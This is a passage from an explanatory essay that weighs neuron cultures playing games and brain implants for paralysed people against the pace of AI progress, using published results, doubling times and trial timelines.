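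This also weakens the comparison between 18 months for Pong and one week for Doom. The 18 months included work on the company's original hardware and software, while Cole started with a finished machine and used a learning algorithm for part of the job. His result shows that the CL1 has become easy to program, but it doesn't show that neurons now learn 78 times as fast.

### Tests with published results

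The grid experiment avoids the main problem with Doom because Zhou and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder fixed during each trial. They tried about 1,300 combinations of settings on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours. With the best 1% of settings, the share of correct moves rose from 39% in the first episode of 30 moves to 53% in the fifth. Guessing would give 33%. In dishes without cells, the share was 10% or less. When the researchers changed which region of the plate stood for which move, the share stayed at around a third or below.

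This is good evidence that the cells learned something. Picking the best settings afterwards inflates the scores, but it should raise all five episodes about equally, so it probably doesn't explain why most of the rise came in the last one. With the best 10% of settings, the improvement was smaller, from 35% to 42%. The task is also so easy that a three-line program (go forward if the food is ahead, otherwise turn towards it) would make the correct move every time.

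Researchers outside the company have found similar limits. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) worked from Dresden with a single culture on a CL1 in Melbourne. They reduced handwritten digits to 16 pixels, stimulated the cells based on those pixels and trained software to identify the digits from the cells' responses. In the best session, the system told a 0 from a 1 with 91.9% accuracy before the cells received any feedback and 95.6% with feedback, so learning by the cells can account for only a few percentage points. With every other way of encoding the digits, accuracy fell once feedback began. When the system had to distinguish four digits, it was right 50.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In 1998, a conventional neural network recognised all ten digits from the same collection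 with about 99% accuracy.

Other groups use brain organoids, three-dimensional clumps of tissue grown from stem cells. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) reports that millimetre-wide organoids classified Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy when researchers combined the organoids' responses. Here, "read" means telling letters apart, not understanding text.

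### What the history implies about pace

Frontier models run on conventional chips, and companies improve them with more computing power, better training methods and more data. A culture of neurons adapts by changing its own connections, and better ways to keep cells alive don't improve language models. Neurons playing Doom is about equally likely whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly, so it gives almost no reason to change one's estimate of the pace. The reinforcement learning in Cole's system is the part most closely related to frontier AI, and it ran on an ordinary computer.

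The history of these experiments doesn't suggest rapid growth either. The flight simulator and Doom demonstrations were 22 years apart, and in both a dish of neurons clumsily controlled a simulation. The number of cells doubled five times between 2004 and 2022, from 25,000 to 800,000, or once every 3.6 years. The Doom demonstration used only a quarter as many as in 2022. DeMarse's dish had 60 electrodes, and the CL1 has about the same number. By comparison, METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon doubled about 15 times between 2019 and 2026.

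The numbers of cells and electrodes are poor measures of ability, however. Measuring how fast ability has grown would require repeating the same task on each generation of hardware, which nobody appears to have done. The field has progressed in other ways. Researchers can now rent cultures over the internet and test hundreds of settings, whereas Potter and DeMarse had to grow their own cells and build much of their equipment.

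Ordinary software reached these milestones much earlier. By 2015 a Google DeepMind program could play Pong better than a professional games tester, and in 2016 programs that had learned from screen images competed against one another in Doom. The games make the neurons' progress look closer to AI's than it is. Potter told Scientific American (2022) that using Pong was "a brilliant decision" because people interested in AI are so keen on anything that can play it.

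### Learning from little data and using little power

The best argument that neurons could rival AI is that they may need less experience to learn. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) compared DishBrain's cultures with three learning algorithms, each limited to 70 episodes of Pong, or about 20 minutes of play. The cultures' rallies became significantly longer during that time, but the algorithms' did not. After the same number of moves in the grid experiment, the best cultures scored 1.18 to 1.25 times as much as a deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of program that mastered Pong. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up.

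If neurons kept this advantage on harder tasks, it would matter a great deal, because frontier models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But the comparisons cover only the start of the algorithms' training. DeepMind's program had about 38 days' worth of practice at each game. The cultures that beat the algorithms at Pong were still averaging only about one hit per rally. The DQN in the grid experiment had only one hidden layer of eight units, though the researchers tested around 9,500 configurations to find its best settings. Given up to 1,000 episodes, it reached about 75% of the maximum score, and nobody knows whether the cultures would do as well.

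Software can also make up for needing more practice by practising faster. With the best settings, each move on the grid took the cells 6 to 12 seconds, including feedback, so 150 moves took 15 to 30 minutes plus rests. A laptop could simulate four times as many moves in a few seconds. This argument is weaker for robots, which can't speed up the physical world. Kagan gives the example of working out how to make a cup of tea in someone else's house, which he says people do better than the best reinforcement-learning systems. But people do this with whole brains, and no cell culture has come close to matching them.

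The claim about energy has the same weakness. Cortical Labs says that its systems need minimal energy, and Feng Guo, who builds computers from organoids, told Scientific American that silicon would need at least a million times the brain's 20 watts for similar computing power. But the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a CL1 has at most about 800,000. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that a rack of 30 CL1s uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts each, which is some 160,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain uses. Much of that power presumably goes to pumps, heating and electronics, so larger cultures could use less per neuron. For now, a laptop running on the same 30 watts would finish the grid task with far less energy.

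The cells also live for only about six months, and what they have learned is lost when they die, while a company can copy a trained model any number of times. Medicine may be a more realistic use. Kagan hopes to test neurological drugs on cells while they perform a task, because he says they respond differently from idle cells. A reader of Cognitive Wonderland who works in the field also expects medicine to be the more realistic use, and doubts that biological computing will produce meaningful results soon. The cells don't have to play well to be useful for drug testing. A dish that returns slightly more than half of the balls is good enough if diseased cells return measurably fewer and a drug restores their performance.

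## Brain implants

Brain implants connect computers to neurons in a person's head. Some of them let paralysed people write, speak through a synthetic voice or use a computer. Unlike neurons in a dish, they depend on AI to work, so progress in AI can improve them.

### How attempted speech becomes text

These implants, also called brain–computer interfaces, use electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls movement to pick up electrical activity, including the spikes of nearby neurons. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles and can leave a person unable to speak, but her brain still produces the signals that used to move her lips and tongue. A decoder translates these signals, as in the Doom demonstration.

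Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, trained a decoder for a woman with ALS. On each day of testing, she first tried to say 260 to 480 sentences shown on a screen, so the researchers knew which words her brain activity corresponded to. An artificial neural network learned from these attempts and those of earlier days to estimate, every 80 milliseconds, the probability that she was attempting each phoneme (speech sound).

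The decoder learns to recognise attempted movements rather than thoughts. It tended to confuse phonemes that the mouth makes in similar ways, and the patterns it relied on resembled mouth movements measured in people who can speak. Two of the four electrode groups were in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with speech, but they gave almost no useful information.

The network got about one phoneme in five wrong, so a language model then looked for the most probable words. Suppose the network gives "bear" a probability of 60% and "pear" 40%. If the sentence so far is "I ate a ripe", the language model might rate "pear" as fifty times more probable than "bear". Combining the two gives odds of 40 × 50 to 60 in favour of "pear", or a probability of 97%. The woman's word error rate was 9.1% with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8% with 125,000 words, although the network made about as many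 phoneme errors in both cases.

Language models also make mistakes harder to spot, because a wrong guess is usually still English. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a man with ALS who used such a system at home, including a sentence he marked as incorrect, "we were to understand or figure out in that moment". He could correct the text by looking at buttons on the screen or moving a cursor with his brain signals. The decoder adjusted itself in the background as those signals drifted.

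### Results since 2004

In 2004 Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive the BrainGate implant, which had 96 electrodes. He learned to move a cursor and open email. Decoding attempted speech came much later. The table's figures for the 78-words-a-minute result and for 2024 come from a review, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, except for the 2024 speed. That is the approximate early speed of that year's participant, as given by Card and colleagues.

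| Reported | System | Words a minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Attempted handwriting | 18 | – |
| 2023 | Attempted speech (Willett and colleagues) | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2023 | Attempted speech, electrodes on the brain's surface | 78 | 25% |
| 2024 | First results from the man with ALS | about 30 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | The same man, copying sentences aloud | 31 | under 1% |
| 2026 | The same man, copying sentences silently | 50 | 3.5% |

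Communication speed more than tripled in 2023 and has not risen since. Implants have since become more accurate, and people can use them for longer and more independently. Over 19 months, the man used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He communicated nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation, and kept a full-time job.

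His everyday results were worse than the tests suggest. He marked 53.3% of his sentences as completely correct straight away, corrected another 12.9% and called 26.1% mostly correct. His sentences averaged nearly 11 words. If errors were independent and the system got 96.5% of words right, as in the silent test, about 68% of such sentences would have been perfect. Tiredness and long, unrehearsed sentences probably explain some of the difference. He also judged strictly, rejecting a sentence if it said "cat" instead of "cats".

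### Neuralink and its rivals

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, is the best-known company in the field. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how, on 28 January 2024, a surgeon removed a circle of Noland Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew threads carrying electrodes into his brain. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016. Within weeks, some of the threads pulled out, and they did not go back in. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'* reports that his control of a computer cursor became slower and less accurate until Neuralink changed its software, after which his performance exceeded its original level.

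Neuralink had implanted 12 people by September 2025 and had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. By late November it reported more than 30. Musk had predicted in July 2024 that about a thousand people would have the implant by 2026. In March 2025 he also promised that someone would receive Blindsight, an implant meant to give blind people sight, before the end of that year, but nobody has received it yet.

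Participants use the implant to move cursors, play games, write code and control a robotic arm. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own figures, reports that some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving their ten fingers. In November 2026 Neuralink connected one participant's implant to an AI agent based on Grok, the chatbot from another of Musk's companies. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that this was a prototype and that the company had published no data on its speed, accuracy or reliability.

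On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first "pivotal" trial, the large study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). The trial will test Neuralink's brain implant in people with ALS. The implant is still experimental, and the company has not announced how many people will take part.

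Synchron avoids open brain surgery by threading a mesh tube through the jugular vein to a blood vessel next to the brain's movement area. Ten people received the first version and used it for tasks such as sending messages and shopping online. The company began testing a wireless second version in 2026 but paused the trial after finding a fault in the cable that carries the signals, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Synchron said that it had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not ordered the pause.

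Paradromics (2026) completed its first long-term implant in June, seven months after the FDA authorised its trial. The patient, a 68-year-old woman in Michigan whose speech had become hard to understand, now uses the implant to talk through a synthetic voice, send texts and make phone calls. It has more than 400 electrodes and, unlike the one Card and colleagues tested, no wire through the skin.

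### How fast neural recording has grown

Researchers often measure progress in the hardware by how many neurons they can record at once. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies from about five decades and found that this number had doubled every 7.4 years. They predicted recordings of around 1,000 neurons within 15 years. In *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, Musacchio (2026) judges that the prediction has largely held, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine. His examples, however, come from laboratory animals.

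The pace may have increased. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Stevenson had shortened his estimate of the doubling time to six years. The blog then fitted two curves to electrode recordings. The first assumed a constant doubling time and gave 4.5 years. The second allowed growth to accelerate, fitted the data better and gave a latest doubling time of 3.6 years. The method gives the most weight to the largest recordings, which are mostly recent, so it favours short doubling times. When Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models, he got 4.5 to 5.6 years. His laboratory's page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven.

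AI's time horizons have grown much faster. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the number of times the 50% horizon doubles while the number of neurons doubles once is

7.4 × 365 / 196 ≈ 14

Even if neuron counts now double every 3.6 years, the horizon doubles almost seven times as often. The number of neurons recorded with light instead of electrodes has grown faster, doubling in a little under two years by xcorr's estimate, but none of the implants above records with light.

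Electrode counts in people have also grown slowly. Neuralink's implant has 1,024, compared with Nagle's 96, which amounts to a doubling every 5.7 years.

### What slows implants down

A company can release a new AI model to millions of people in a day, but each brain implant requires an operation, and the brain reacts to the implant. Tissue moves, and scars can form around electrodes and weaken the signal. Neuralink made changes in response when Arbaugh's threads retracted, and it says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

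Nobody knows how safe the implants are over many years. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that published studies are hard to compare because they involve few patients, some of whom appear in more than one study, and often lack long-term follow-up. In January 2026 Neuralink, which then had 21 participants, said that it had recorded no serious adverse events caused by its device. That record doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If the true risk of such an event were 13% per person, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 21 people.

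Approval takes years too. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) reports that participants in Neuralink's pivotal trial should expect to commit about 24 months and that the FDA may then need 12 to 18 months to review an application. If every participant had surgery in January 2027 and Neuralink applied 24 months later, the FDA would decide between January and July 2030. Neuralink might apply earlier with partial results, but recruiting patients could take much longer than a month.

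Rules can slow the use of an implant that already works. For the first nine months, the man in Card and colleagues' study could use his implant only when a research assistant was present, and he averaged 3.7 hours on the days he used it. After the trial's terms changed to let his carers connect the equipment, he averaged 9.5 hours. Regulators could relax such rules more quickly, but it would still take more than a year to find out whether an electrode lasts ten years.

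### What implants can reveal about AI

Willett and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that better AI improves implants. They reprocessed the woman's recordings with a better language model, and the word error rate fell from 23.8% to 17.4% without any change to her implant or brain activity.

They also estimated that each doubling of the number of electrodes multiplied the error rate by about 0.57. The man with ALS had about twice as many useful electrodes as the woman, which would reduce her error rate from 23.8% to about 14%. His was 2.5%, which more electrodes alone would have achieved only after about four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as better software, better placement of the electrodes or differences between the two patients.

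The man's later results avoid that problem because they come from the same person with the same implant. His error rate in copying tests fell from 2.5% to 0.8% after the researchers replaced the older neural network with a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. More training data may also have helped.

Neuralink is trying to learn from many patients at once. The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company has trained software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. In one experiment, a model trained on one participant outperformed another participant's existing decoder after the company adjusted only 1% of it. If this works for most people, new patients will spend less time on training, even with the same electrodes.

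AI can also make implants more useful without making them more accurate. Suppose a user takes a minute to dictate a 50-word request, and an agent then does an hour's work on the computer. The agent has saved the user far more time than a slightly faster decoder could.

These examples show that AI helps implants, but they are weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing now. The language model behind the 2023 record predicted each word from the two before it, a technique decades older than ChatGPT. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and the man's decoder began using it only about eight years later. Old AI can therefore improve an implant dramatically, and would do so even if frontier models had stopped improving in 2024.

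Better electrodes and surgery are even weaker evidence about AI progress. If Synchron repairs its cable or Neuralink's threads stay in place, patients will benefit, but language models won't improve as a result. Nor is a failed cable evidence that AI is slowing down.

### The idea of a merger

Some people think implants and AI belong to a single trend that will end with humans and machines merging. Vance reports that people in Silicon Valley call this "the Merge" and that Musk believes in it. Musk hopes implants will eventually let people send information faster than they can speak or type. Kurzweil described an earlier version of this idea in his 2001 essay, which treated brain scanning and computing as examples of the same law of accelerating returns. He expected microscopic robots in the brain to connect people to virtual worlds by about 2030.

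Both technologies may be growing exponentially, as the argument assumes, but two quantities that double at very different rates move further apart. At 7.4 years per doubling, going from 1,000 neurons to the brain's 86 billion would take about 195 years. Even at 3.6 years per doubling, it would take about 95. An implant doesn't need every neuron, since a few hundred electrodes are enough for speech, but the neuron counts don't support a date near 2030.

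The argument is somewhat stronger because progress in AI and brain implants has some common causes, including better chip manufacturing, cheaper data storage and machine learning. But AI companies can also progress by building larger data centres, which don't help surgeons or shorten a two-year trial.

The argument also assumes that a faster connection would bring people closer to AI. So far, implants have mainly restored abilities that people had lost. Neuralink says that several participants control a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, which is a great achievement for someone who cannot move but would be no improvement for a healthy person. A healthy person can also already talk to a chatbot at 160 words a minute, nearly three times as fast as the man with ALS could write. The speech implants only send information out of the brain. The AI runs on an external computer,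 and its answers reach the user through his eyes and ears, as they do for everyone else.
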